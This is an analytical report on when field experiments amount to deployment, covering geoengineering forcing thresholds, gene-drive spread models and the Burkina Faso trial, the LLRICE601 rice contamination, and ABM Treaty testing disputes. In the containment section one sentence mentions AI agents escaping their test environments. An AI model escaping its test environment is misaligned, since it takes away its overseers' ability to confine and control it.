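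Local effects would be harder still to establish. MacMynowski and colleagues found that, even at 1 watt, detecting a change in local temperature with 95 per cent confidence would take more than 50 years in most places, and longer for rainfall. If a country blamed the test for a drought, neither it nor the organisers could prove during that time whether the test was the cause.

The 2011 paper answers Robock's argument about weather but not his argument about droplets. In the model, temperature responded almost in proportion to forcing, so a test at a fraction of full strength could still reveal something about the response at full strength. But the model dimmed the Sun and did not address how droplets grow, as MacMynowski and his colleagues acknowledged.

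Researchers disagree less about whether such a test would be deployment. MacMynowski and colleagues themselves write that tests large enough to detect globally "could accurately be described as sub-scale deployment". Robock and his colleagues were right that a test able to reveal anything about the climate's response must be large enough to count as deployment by its physical effects, but wrong that it must be full-scale.

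### What the moratorium threshold excludes

Keith helped write both the 2011 paper and the 2013 proposal, but neither applies the formula to the thresholds, so this report does the calculation here. At the moratorium threshold, u is 0.01, and s for global temperature is 0.83. For an error of 0.25, N has to be about 232,000 years. At 1 watt, the same accuracy takes about 23 years, since a forcing a hundred times stronger needs one ten-thousandth of the time.

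The threshold is an annual average, whereas u is the peak of a forcing that rises and falls, so the two do not match exactly. If the average were half the peak, the peak could reach 0.02 watts and the test would take about 58,000 years. Better statistics could also shorten the test, because the formula does not use physical knowledge about where and how a response should appear. MacMynowski and his colleagues regarded their times as upper bounds for that reason. But even if a better method improved the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold, the test at 0.01 watts would still take more than 2,000 years.

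Parson and Keith suggested setting the moratorium threshold at the point where a global response becomes barely detectable. By this formula, their figure of 0.01 watts is well below that point. At that forcing, it would take about 40,000 years to establish with 95 per cent confidence that global temperature had responded at all. Detecting a response within a decade would require a forcing of about 0.6 watts.

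In practice, the threshold rules out tests of how the climate responds while allowing studies of how aerosols form and behave. It suits a research-only restriction because a permitted test can't measurably alter the world's climate. But governments couldn't base a decision to end the moratorium on a successful climate test, since any such test would break it. They would have to rely on models, volcanic eruptions and what they had learned about aerosols from the small experiments.

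### The smallest informative experiment

Researchers have also recently studied how small an outdoor experiment can be and still teach scientists something they need to know. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding a project on this. The answer depends on what scientists hope to learn.

O'Loughlin, a philosopher, and Visioni, a climate scientist, argue in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* that small experiments are useful mainly for improving parts of climate models. A global model divides the atmosphere into boxes far too large to show individual droplets forming and colliding, so modellers represent these processes with simplified equations, which differ between models. A measurement in a real plume can show which equations are wrong. O'Loughlin and Visioni accept that small experiments cannot settle most questions about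 the climate as a whole, such as what would happen to the monsoons.

They also separate such experiments from feasibility tests, which show whether equipment works. An operator learns something by flying an aircraft to see how high it can go, but the flight doesn't improve a climate model. They admit the boundary is sometimes unclear, since a nozzle that can't make droplets of the intended size would give modellers a reason to simulate a different size. A limit on forcing does not separate the two, because a feasibility test may release nothing.

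The most detailed plans come from Reflective, an organisation that supports research on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) and favours outdoor experiments. Its *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out a programme that moves from laboratory work and modelling to small releases, then a much larger release, and finally monitored cooling.

The small experiment would use about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide per release, less than 2 per cent of what the world's aircraft emit in a day. A modified aircraft would release the gas, and other aircraft and balloons would follow the plume for two to four weeks. Reflective wants at least two field seasons, with one or two releases in each. It estimates that one release would change temperature by at most a hundred-thousandth of a degree, which no instrument could detect.

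Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* identifies three poorly understood processes: how the gas mixes in the aircraft's wake, how the plume then spreads, and how new particles form. All three happen early in a plume's life and affect what happens later, so scientists can learn a lot from a single planeload. They can't get the same information from a volcano, because an aircraft leaves a narrow, concentrated trail.

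A test that could be tracked for only a few weeks would miss much of the particles' growth. Much of the sulphur dioxide would still be unreacted gas by then, and the particles would go on colliding and growing for months. Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* therefore proposes a release of about 25,000 tonnes over one season, at around 250 tonnes a day. The aerosol would spread across a hemisphere and remain visible to satellites for many months. The Ruang volcano released roughly twelve times as much in 2024 without any measurable effect on the climate.

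This larger release would partly answer Robock's argument about droplets. Later flights would inject gas into air that already contained aerosol from earlier flights, so scientists could observe the effect of the existing particles. But 25,000 tonnes is one two-hundredth of the annual injection that Robock and his colleagues considered, so the cloud would be much thinner than in a deployment. Scientists would still need models to predict how droplets grow in a dense cloud.

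Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty in SAI* estimates how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty about efficacy, the cooling achieved for each million tonnes injected per year. Its range for efficacy, based on four climate models, is 0.07 to 0.17°C. It attributes about 40 per cent of the variance in efficacy to uncertainty about particle size, and estimates that the 10-tonne experiments would resolve about 60 per cent of that, or about a quarter of the total variance. It estimates that the 25,000-tonne experiment could reduce the uncertainty by up to two thirds. The remaining uncertainty would concern how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of aerosol, which none of these experiments would measure.

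These figures make the small experiment look better than it is, because the quarter is a reduction in variance and the two thirds is a reduction in the width of a range. Reducing the variance by a quarter would narrow the range by only about an eighth. The estimate for the small experiment also assumes that it would halve the uncertainty about the largest particles, an assumption Reflective calls subjective. If the plume thins out too quickly, scientists might not be able to measure those particles at all. Both estimates assume that the experiments succeed completely.

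*We can safely experiment with reflecting sunlight away from Earth*, a 2025 newspaper article co-written by Reflective's leader and reposted on e-mc2.gr, compares the whole sequence of tests to clinical trials. In the last phase, operators would deliberately cool the planet by perhaps 0.1°C over five years, which the article calls a slow deployment. That cooling would need a forcing of at least about 0.2 watts per square metre, judging by the sensitivity of the model that MacMynowski and his colleagues used. By their formula, five years at that level would leave an error more than twice as large as the temperature response. Scientists would therefore learn very little about how far the aerosol layer had cooled the planet, though they would learn much about the layer itself.

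A regulator has to convert tonnes into watts to compare these plans with the 2013 thresholds. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a study of how several countries might coordinate an injection programme, gives a rough scale of 17 million tonnes of solid particles aloft for a forcing of 2.5 watts. Reflective's efficacy figures for sulphur dioxide imply a similar ratio. The first two forcings below are rough because they come from applying that scale to material that stays up for a full year.

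| Test | Global forcing, watts per square metre | Position in the 2013 proposal | What scientists could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10-tonne release | 0.0000015 | Just above the lower threshold | How particles form in the first weeks |
| 25,000 tonnes in a season | 0.004 | Between the thresholds | How aerosol grows, spreads and falls out |
| Cooling of 0.1°C over five years | 0.2 or more | Moratorium | How a sustained layer behaves |
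| A decade of varying forcing | 0.4 at peak | Moratorium | A loose upper limit on the temperature response |
| Two decades of varying forcing | 1 at peak | Moratorium | The temperature response, to about 25 per cent |

The aerosol experiments fall below 0.01 watts, and useful tests of the climate's response would have to be far above it. An experiment at 0.05 watts, for example, would need a large fleet and still show almost nothing about temperature or rainfall. Governments could therefore raise the moratorium threshold as much as tenfold without allowing any of the climate tests in the table. They have less room to lower it, because a threshold below about 0.004 watts would exclude the 25,000-tonne experiment.

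At this ratio, a 10-tonne release would cross the lower threshold unless the particles fell out within about eight months, which would bring the annual average below the limit. The 25,000-tonne experiment falls between the two thresholds, which casts doubt on Parson and Keith's expectation that scientists would have little interest in that range. Reflective thinks that the aircraft, storage and ground facilities for that experiment would approach those needed for deployment, and that a decision to go ahead would probably mean governments were seriously considering use. This is one reason people fear that research makes deployment harder to refuse.

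Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, find the same difficulty across the field. They describe fourteen kinds of plausible experiment, using stratospheric aerosols, brighter marine clouds or thinner high-altitude clouds. Some are feasible under existing rules. Others are possible with existing technology but would probably cross regulatory thresholds, and the most distant would need new forms of governance. They argue that many experiments of high scientific value fall into the middle group, which a simple division into small and large ignores.

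The meaning of the labels can also shift if no numbers define them. *Composite sub-micron solid particles engineered to enable safe, controllable, efficient, and practical SAI* (2026), a design study for manufactured particles, uses "intermediate scale" for a forcing of about 0.3 watts, thirty times Parson and Keith's threshold for a moratorium. A government applying the 2010 decision could find experts to support very different readings of "small-scale".

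### Local effects and repeated releases

A global average can hide a strong local effect. In Parson and Keith's measure, a change of 1 watt per square metre over 10,000 square kilometres counts the same as 100 watts per square metre over 100 square kilometres for the same period. People living under the second experiment would have much more reason to object. A limit on forcing also doesn't cover harms unrelated to sunlight, such as ozone damage from a new kind of particle, so ordinary environmental rules would have to cover those.

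This matters most for marine cloud brightening, in which ships or shore stations spray sea salt to make low clouds more reflective. According to SRM360, a team from Southern Cross University in Australia is testing sprayers that might one day cool the Great Barrier Reef during heatwaves. The team regards this as local adaptation, not solar geoengineering. If operators eventually reflected an extra 10 watts per square metre over 1,000 square kilometres of reef for two weeks, the global annual average would be under 0.0000008 watts per square metre, below the threshold for permitted research. Yet this would be full deployment for its intended purpose, cooling the reef, so a limit based on the global climate cannot exclude deployment whose benefits are local.

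*Defining Scales of Field Studies and Experiments to Assess Marine Cloud Brightening* (Doherty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed alternative, with six scales of experiment defined by area, duration and the change in energy. It ties each study to a scientific goal and to the effects that researchers could detect. Researchers would have to pass a review based on physical and social criteria before moving up a scale. A regulator could use such a scheme to limit local intensity separately from total size, but would have to exercise more judgement than with a single number.

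Another weakness is that small releases add up. Ten thousand experiments in a year, each just under the lower threshold, would together reach the threshold for the moratorium. At the ratio used above, each could release almost 7 tonnes of particles, for a total of nearly 70,000 tonnes. Any deployment by aircraft would consist of flights that each had no noticeable effect on the climate, so a rule applied to each flight separately would not prohibit any of them.

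Parson and Keith's proposal does not specify whether a regulator should apply a threshold to each release, each research programme or everything a country permits. This matters even for the 10-tonne experiment, in which Reflective plans one or two releases per season over at least two seasons. A single release might stay below the lower threshold if its particles fell out quickly, but two in the same year might not.

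Repeated releases can also earn money while staying within a size limit. Make Sunsets, an American company, sends up balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that the company had released 213 balloons by its own count, and that the quantities were too small to have any measurable benefit for the climate. O'Loughlin and Visioni point out that the releases are not experiments, because nobody collects data from them. A size limit that allowed small releases of every kind would let the company keep selling credits. Parson and Keith avoid this in principle by allowing small releases only for valuable research, but a regulator then has to judge purpose again.

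The obvious remedy for accumulation is a ceiling on the total amount released. In *Field Experiments*, Wake Smith (2025) expects early stratospheric experiments to involve many planeload-sized releases over several years, using different substances in different locations. He thinks countries outside the programme will want agreed ceilings on both the mass and the frequency of releases. Parson and Keith's proposed public registry could provide the necessary count. However, a worldwide ceiling would create a new dispute, because one country's programme could use up the whole allowance.

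Regulators would also need to know who had released what. Winds soon mix aerosols from different sources, so measuring the total in the stratosphere would not identify an operator who had exceeded a quota. *From Particles to Policy* proposes adding tags to manufactured particles so that inspectors can trace samples to their source. Tagging would be much harder with sulphur dioxide because its droplets form in the air after release, so inspectors would probably have to rely on records of flights and gas purchases.

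Those records would give the mass of material in tonnes, not the forcing in watts. At the levels in Parson and Keith's proposal, the forcing is too weak to measure directly, so a regulator has to calculate it from the number and size of the particles. Reflective's four models differ by nearly a factor of two in how much haze they predict from a given mass of sulphur dioxide, and the 10-tonne experiments are meant to reduce that disagreement. A regulator who needs to know in advance whether an experiment is permitted would do better with a limit in tonnes for each material, set cautiously from the estimated forcing and revised as measurements improve.

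## Field trials of organisms that can spread

A limit in tonnes suits an aerosol because the amount only falls after release, so the regulator knows that the amount released is the most that will ever be present. This isn't true of anything that reproduces. A dozen animals may leave no descendants or millions, and the number released is little help in predicting which.

The hardest case is the gene drive, a genetic element that parents pass to more than half of their offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms its carriers. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024. Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*.

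### How a homing drive copies itself

A mosquito has two copies of each chromosome and passes one of them at random to each offspring. An engineered gene on one copy therefore normally reaches half the offspring. If the gene makes its carriers a little less fertile, it becomes rarer each generation and eventually disappears.

A homing drive avoids this by copying itself onto the other chromosome. Scientists insert a gene for a cutting enzyme, from the gene-editing system CRISPR, at a chosen point in the mosquito's DNA. Beside it they insert a sequence that produces a guide molecule, which steers the enzyme to the same point on the partner chromosome. When a modified mosquito mates with a wild one, their offspring inherit one chromosome with the drive and one without. In the cells that will become eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the chromosome that lacks the drive. The cell often repairs the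 cut by using the intact partner as a template, which copies the whole drive across. Almost all the eggs or sperm then carry the drive, and the copying repeats in the next generation.

Some drives alter a population, for instance by adding a gene that stops mosquitoes from carrying the malaria parasite. Others suppress the population, including one from the research consortium Target Malaria that disrupts a gene called doublesex and makes females with two copies sterile. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that this drive controlled mosquito populations in large laboratory cages over a year.

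### When a rare drive spreads

Whether a drive spreads from a small start depends on its conversion rate, c, and its fitness cost, k. The conversion rate is the probability that the drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome. The fitness cost is the fraction by which one copy reduces an animal's expected number of offspring.

While the drive is rare, nearly every carrier has one copy and mates with a wild partner. Half of the carrier's eggs or sperm would have the drive anyway, and conversion adds a fraction c of the other half, for a total of (1 + c)/2. In a stable population an average animal leaves two offspring, so a carrier leaves 2(1 − k). Multiplying these gives the number of carriers that replace each carrier:

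2(1 − k) × (1 + c)/2 = (1 + c)(1 − k)

The drive spreads if this factor is greater than 1. With a conversion rate of 0.9 and a fitness loss of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 × 0.9, or 1.71. A drive that starts at 0.1 per cent of the population reaches about 7 per cent after eight generations and about 12 per cent after nine. An ordinary gene with the same fitness loss would have fallen to about 0.04 per cent by then.

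The factor does not depend on the size of the release. Cutting this release to a tenth would delay the drive by a little over four generations, or a few months for a malaria mosquito. The factor also explains how a gene for sterility can spread, since females with two copies are very rare until the drive is common.

This simplified model assumes a large population that mates at random. It applies only while the drive is rare, because growth slows once carriers often mate with each other. It also leaves out chance, which can eliminate a handful of animals regardless of their genes.

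Its most important omission is resistance. Cells sometimes repair the cut by joining the loose ends instead of copying the partner, and this usually changes the target so that the enzyme no longer recognises it. Some wild animals already have resistant variants of the target. If the drive lowers the fitness of its carriers and a resistant variant does not, the resistant variant eventually outcompetes the drive.

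### How few animals are enough

In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) used simulations that included both resistance and chance. They found that resistance stops an alteration drive from taking over completely but usually doesn't stop it from becoming common first. Some scientists had suggested that resistance would stop a drive from establishing itself in the wild, and might even act as a safeguard for experiments.

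One set of simulations began with the release of 15 animals, each with two copies of the drive, into a population of 500. The drive reduced its carriers' fitness by 10 per cent and converted only half of the partner chromosomes. Its frequency still peaked at about 35 per cent on average before resistance reduced it. To keep the average peak below 10 per cent, more than half the population had to be resistant from the start, but a survey of wild flour beetles had found resistance at about 10 per cent on average.

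In these calculations, a release of ten animals was almost certain to lead to invasion. The equivalent for malaria mosquitoes would be a few dozen, because they have larger families and the fate of a small release therefore depends more on chance. A field trial would normally use far more mosquitoes than that.

Noble and colleagues then divided the population into five groups of 100 and released the drive in one of them. When one animal moved between groups every two generations on average, a moderately efficient drive was virtually certain to invade at least one other group. A test site would therefore have to be almost perfectly isolated.

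The simulated populations were small and abstract, without seasons, predators or geography, and laboratory animals may mate poorly in the wild. The results also cover only alteration drives. A suppression drive could destroy the local population and itself before any carrier left the area. Noble and colleagues suspected that suppression drives would be about as invasive, because an earlier model of one had predicted a similar number of carriers over time. But they called for explicit models before anyone relied on this. The case against field trials is therefore weaker for the doublesex drive, which is a suppression drive, than for the alteration drives they simulated.

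### Whether the first trial is already deployment

*Conservation demands safe gene drive* (2017), by Kevin Esvelt and the geneticist Neil Gemmell, explained what this meant for regulation. It discussed New Zealand's plan to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. Esvelt, who also worked on the simulations, had earlier proposed using CRISPR-based drives for conservation, and in the paper he called that proposal a mistake.

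Esvelt and Gemmell expected a self-spreading drive to eliminate rats from an island, but only after several years, during which rats carrying it could reach other countries on ships. People might also move the rats on purpose, because rats cost the United States an estimated $19 billion a year. Someone had already smuggled a rabbit virus into New Zealand to reduce farm losses. The US National Academies had recommended field trials of self-spreading drives in 2016. Esvelt and Gemmell replied that such a trial would probably amount to an uncontrollable release, and that a safe field trial was "likely to be an oxymoron".

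If they are right, the trial's physical effects make it a de facto deployment. An aerosol experiment has to be very large before this happens, but a trial of a self-spreading gene drive could begin with the same small release of mosquitoes as a deployment.

Supporters of field trials reply that researchers can proceed in stages. *How should the applications of genome editing be assessed and regulated?* reports that EASAC, a body of European science academies, endorsed the National Academies' phased approach, which would let regulators evaluate safety and efficacy before deciding on use. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* adds that campaigners vividly describe the risks of gene drives but not the risks of doing nothing. This is a serious point because malaria kills so many people, and it justifies much more than token research in cages and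 on modified mosquitoes without gene drives.

But the staged approach fails at the first open release of a self-spreading drive. The World Health Organization's guidance on modified mosquitoes separates small field trials from large ones, though it acknowledges that this division is impractical for drives that can spread indefinitely. Suppose a drive advances 20 kilometres a year and researchers want to compare malaria cases in villages with and without it. For a two-year trial, the comparison villages must be more than 40 kilometres away. The drive keeps spreading after the trial ends, so the comparison villages become part of the release.

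An isolated site, such as an island in a lake, would delay the spread of a gene drive. People have less reason to smuggle mosquitoes than rats, but boats and wind can carry them, and the simulations suggest that a few carriers could be enough to spread the drive elsewhere. Isolation is a more convincing safeguard for laboratories. A malaria mosquito that escaped in London would find no wild population of its species to breed with. Esvelt and Gemmell recommended such distant laboratories for malaria research. As of April 2026, there were still no gene-drive mosquitoes in African laboratories, according to New Vision's *Can gene drive technology help Uganda* (2026).

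Researchers could also change the drive itself by splitting its components into a series in which each one drives the next, called a daisy-chain drive. Nothing drives the first component, so only half the offspring inherit it and it gradually disappears. The second then loses its driver and disappears too, and so on down the chain until the whole drive stops. A longer chain spreads further before it stops.

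Other drive designs spread only if they start above a threshold share of the population. In one type, called underdominance, animals with one modified and one wild parent are less fit than either pure type. The rarer type mostly mates with the more common one and has less fit offspring, so it tends to die out. A few migrants therefore cannot establish the drive elsewhere. Limiting the size of a release makes sense for drives like this, because the number released determines whether they spread.

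Both approaches would make a trial much easier to confine but less informative. Malaria mosquitoes live across much of Africa, and a self-spreading drive is attractive because a small release could reach all of them. Researchers who tested a fading drive would learn how well it converts chromosomes and how its carriers fare outdoors, but not how far a self-spreading version would go or what would happen over decades.

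### The rules on releases and the end of the Burkina Faso project

In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to consider releasing gene-drive organisms only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures to manage the risks. They also asked governments to seek the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities where appropriate. These conditions explicitly cover releases for research. The parties' 2010 decision on geoengineering exempted small, controlled studies, so the 2018 decision is stricter about research, though no more enforceable.

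The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a binding agreement under the same convention, has an easier import procedure for modified organisms in "contained use". The organisms must be inside a facility, under measures that effectively limit their contact with the outside world, so an open field trial does not qualify even if scientists monitor it closely. If a release may accidentally cross a border and is likely to cause significant harm, the government responsible must notify the affected countries but does not need their permission.

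Permission for a trial comes mainly from the country where it takes place, and that country's government can withdraw it. In July 2025, Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved Target Malaria's release of genetically modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive. The males carried a gene that made nearly all their offspring male, and only female mosquitoes bite. This was an intermediate step toward a gene drive, after an earlier release of modified mosquitoes in 2019.

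On 11 August the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. A week later police searched the researchers and sealed their laboratories, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). On 22 August the government announced it had ended the project. The scientists killed the mosquitoes in their insectary, and the government sent a team to spray the village with insecticide. UA.News reports that the authorities cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, while Target Malaria said it had always complied with national law.

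The government could end this trial because the mosquitoes had no self-spreading drive. Even if some survived the spraying, their modification would have become rarer over the following generations. If they had carried a drive, a spray that killed 99 per cent of the 16,000 would have left 160, well above the few dozen that the simulations suggest are enough for it to spread, and their offspring would have added to the problem.

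*Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reported that the closure also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda. The Uganda Virus Research Institute has since been studying the male-bias mosquitoes, which also have no gene drive, under controlled conditions. In Ghana, Target Malaria is studying local mosquitoes and consulting communities and policymakers. Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive* (2026) states that all of the organization's gene drive research is still in the laboratory and that the organization hopes to start field trials by 2030 in an African country with malaria.

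African regulators are preparing for that decision. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 countries met in Accra for a workshop on regulating genetic methods of pest control. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, has asked who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release. The second question should come first, because the power to withdraw a permit is useless to a government that cannot stop the release.

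### The rice that outlasted its trials

An organism without a gene drive can still outlast a trial if people unknowingly multiply it. In the late 1990s a company that later became part of Bayer CropScience engineered a rice called LLRICE601 to survive a common weedkiller, as a backup for a similar variety. The *Draft Environmental Assessment* by USDA APHIS, the American agency that regulates such crops, records field tests from 1998 to 2001. The company then dropped the rice without seeking approval to sell it.

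The rules required that trial crops not persist in the environment or mix with other plants. In January 2006 Riceland, a farmers' cooperative, detected engineered rice in the commercial supply, and Bayer later identified it as LLRICE601. Rice had looked easy to confine because it mostly pollinates itself and its pollen lives for only five to ten minutes. The US government made the discovery public on 18 August, about five years after the trials had ended.

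Investigators traced LLRICE601 to Cheniere, a popular conventional variety. Both had grown at a research station in Crowley, Louisiana, between 1999 and 2001. KREI, a Korean research institute that summarised the official findings, says they were 210 feet apart in the first year, 3,000 in the second and 165 in the third. The American standard for breeding pure seed required at most 50 feet between rice varieties. A university press release reposted by GMWatch, a campaign site, reported traces of LLRICE601 in Cheniere seed from 2003. This was foundation seed, which growers multiply to produce the seed they sell to farmers, so each round of multiplication would have reproduced the contamination too.

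The investigation took more than 8,500 staff hours and covered over 45 sites, the US Department of Agriculture reported (USDA 2007). Officials tested 396 samples from 57 varieties but could not establish how LLRICE601 had got into Cheniere. Pollen might have drifted between the plots, or someone might have mixed the seed. Cheniere seed from 1999 to 2002 might have shown when the contamination began, but nobody had kept any. Weiss (2007), in *Probe Into Tainted Rice Ends*, reported that field maps and records of machinery cleaning were also missing.

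Investigators also could not determine how a second experimental rice, LLRICE604, got into another commercial variety. The two rices had not been grown at the station at the same time, so direct cross-pollination was unlikely. The department took no enforcement action in either case, citing a lack of evidence.

The US Food and Drug Administration said the rice posed no food safety concern. Farmdoc daily's *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* reports that rice futures nonetheless fell by nearly 14 per cent and European shops removed American rice. Cornucopia Institute's *Auditors recommend agencies look into economic impacts* gives an official estimate that the contamination cost American farmers up to $1 billion. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay growers up to $750 million while denying negligence.

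In November 2006, three months after the public announcement, the department lifted its restrictions on LLRICE601. It had grounds to do so because it had already approved two very similar varieties. But the rice was already in the food supply, so the department was no longer deciding whether to let it in.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted six known unauthorised releases of engineered crops into food, animal feed or crops grown for either, and thought more were likely (GAO 2008). Known releases were rare compared with the more than 13,000 field trials that officials had authorised by 2007. But GAO found that the department could not inspect every site and that developers had reported most of the known releases themselves. The true number could be higher, because a developer who has stopped working on a crop has little reason to keep looking for it.

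### What containment has to show

These cases suggest that a release for research should count as a "trial" only if its organisers can show beforehand that they can confine the organisms, detect an escape and end the release.

Showing confinement requires evidence about what happens to the few organisms that get out, since some probably will. A gene drive would die away outside the test site if its factor there were below 1 or if it needed a high starting frequency to spread. Distance alone is weaker evidence, since the two varieties at Crowley mixed even though their plots were well over the standard distance apart.

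To detect spread, a team needs a reliable test for the modification and enough samples from beyond the site. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a modification that one mosquito in a thousand carries, it has to test about 3,000 mosquitoes. With 300, it has the same chance only if about one in a hundred carries it. The drive in the earlier example would take just over four generations to spread from one mosquito in a thousand to one in a hundred. The organisers should also keep reference samples and records after the trial ends, and someone should have the money and the duty to go on testing. The same applies to anything that can copy itself or that others can copy, including AI agents that escape their test environments.

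Ending a trial means removing what it released, which is much harder than stopping further releases. Researchers have proposed a second drive that would overwrite the first, but *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that this would leave engineered genes in the population. Other designs would let operators switch a drive off from outside, perhaps by making its carriers less fertile. *Mathematical modeling of self-contained CRISPR gene drive reversal systems* explores these only in theory, and some of them would need continuous treatment of the wild population. Regulators shouldn't count an untested method as a way to end a trial.

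The male-bias mosquitoes in Burkina Faso could meet all three requirements, and a well-designed fading drive might. A self-spreading drive cannot currently meet the third, even if scientists monitor it closely and publish everything they learn. That is not a decisive reason against using one for malaria, and Esvelt and Gemmell themselves made an exception for malaria, provided that all the affected countries could agree. But those countries would need to agree on deployment before the first field trial, because they might be unable to reverse the decision afterwards.

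## Rules that stop at an observable event

Some rules restrict an event that outsiders can recognise, such as a nuclear explosion, whatever the organisers hope to learn from it. Work that stops short of the event is permitted by default. Regulators can then mostly avoid judging motives, calculating watts or predicting how far a mosquito gene will spread, which they can easily get wrong. Governments have written rules like this for missile defences, nuclear explosions, edited human embryos and self-driving cars.

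### Field tests under the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Both governments feared that if one built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to get through it. Each could keep two small defensive sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each. Under Article V they also agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A country with a working design could quickly spread such weapons across its territory, so the negotiators wanted to stop them well before production.

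The treaty did not restrict research, but it also did not define where research ended and development began. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in 1972 that the ban on development took effect when field testing began on a prototype or a breadboard model, a rough version built to see whether the parts work together. Laboratory work remained legal, even on weapons that the treaty barred both countries from deploying.

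Smith said verification was an important reason for drawing the line there. The two countries checked on each other with satellites and other intelligence equipment. A satellite can photograph a test range, and a radar can follow an interceptor in flight, but neither can show what engineers do indoors. American officials learned this from a Soviet laser at Sary Shagan, Kazakhstan, which the Defense Department believed could attack satellites. When the Soviet government let American visitors inside in 1989, they found a 20-kilowatt laser, about a hundredth as powerful as the largest American weapon laser.

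Soviet negotiators nevertheless tried to restrict work inside the laboratory. In 1983 President Reagan had announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop missile defences, partly with weapons in space. In 1985 the Soviet Union proposed banning such weapons, including scientific research on them. The CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986) describes how this position changed. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had conceded from the start that a ban on writing papers in a laboratory would be hard to verify. Mikhail Gorbachev argued that satellites able to read car number plates could certainly monitor field tests. By mid-1986 the Soviets had dropped the reference to research and instead proposed banning mockups and test models of space-based defences, indoors as well as outdoors, and letting each side inspect the other's laboratories.

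A ban on mockups would have affected the two countries differently. According to the CIA, Soviet engineers built mockups only after their government had approved full-scale development of a weapon, while American engineers often built them before anyone had chosen a design. The ban would therefore have stopped an American project at a much more tentative stage, so field testing was a fairer line as well as a more visible one.

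### The broad interpretation

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts, such as lasers. Under this "broad" interpretation, the United States could test a laser weapon in orbit but not deploy one. Congress and several allies objected. Eight days later the secretary of state, George Shultz, called the broad interpretation "fully justified" but said that SDI would keep to the restrictive one for the time being.

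The disagreement was narrower than the uproar suggested. Harbour explains in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989) that both camps agreed the treaty permitted all research, as well as field tests of fixed, land-based defences at agreed ranges, and forbade deploying lasers and other new types of defence. They disagreed over whether a country could develop and test new types that were mobile or based in space.

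Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the main case for the broad interpretation. Article II of the treaty lists interceptor missiles, launchers and radars as the components of an ABM system. Sofaer argued that the treaty's ordinary restrictions applied only to those types, and that anything newer came under Agreed Statement D, a supplement that requires the two governments to discuss limits if systems based on "other physical principles" appear. The supplement does not mention a ban on testing. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a legal paper on the same side, added that the restrictive interpretation would make Agreed Statement D superfluous, because the main articles would already cover future systems. Sofaer also claimed that Soviet negotiators had refused to accept limits on future technology, which would mean that the United States was observing a restriction the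 Soviets had never agreed to.

Defenders of the restrictive interpretation replied that Article II defines an ABM system by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and then describes it as "currently consisting of" the three components. Harbour points out that "currently" would be unnecessary if the list were meant to be complete. Agreed Statement D also refers to future devices as "ABM systems", the term Article V uses in its ban on testing in space. Agreed Statement D was not superfluous under this reading, because it spelled out a ban on deployment that Article III only implied and gave a standard for deciding when a new device counted as a component.

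The history also favours the restrictive interpretation. In September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that the wording of Article V covered any type of present or future component. Both governments then acted on that understanding for thirteen years, and all but one of the senior American negotiators rejected the new interpretation. This evidence outweighs Sofaer's argument about redundancy, though that argument deserved an answer.

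Internal advice published by the State Department's Office of the Historian concluded that the administration did not need the broad interpretation, because the traditional one allowed its whole five-year, $26 billion research programme. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported the broad interpretation, described the research done under the traditional one as vigorous, but argued that planning for some later projects could not begin without the change. Another internal document in the Office of the Historian's collection discusses whether carrying a new kind of sensor might exempt a launcher from the old limits, and reports that some people favoured an interpretation "broader than the broad interpretation". From 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional limits. The treaty held in this period largely because Congress controlled the money,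 and did not depend on Soviet satellites detecting a violation.

### What counted as a component

Smith's definition established when development began, but people still had to decide whether a device tested in the field was a component. The restrictions did not apply to adjuncts, which were devices that only assisted a defence. The Defense Department therefore approved field tests of devices it judged unable to substitute for an interceptor, a launcher or a radar.

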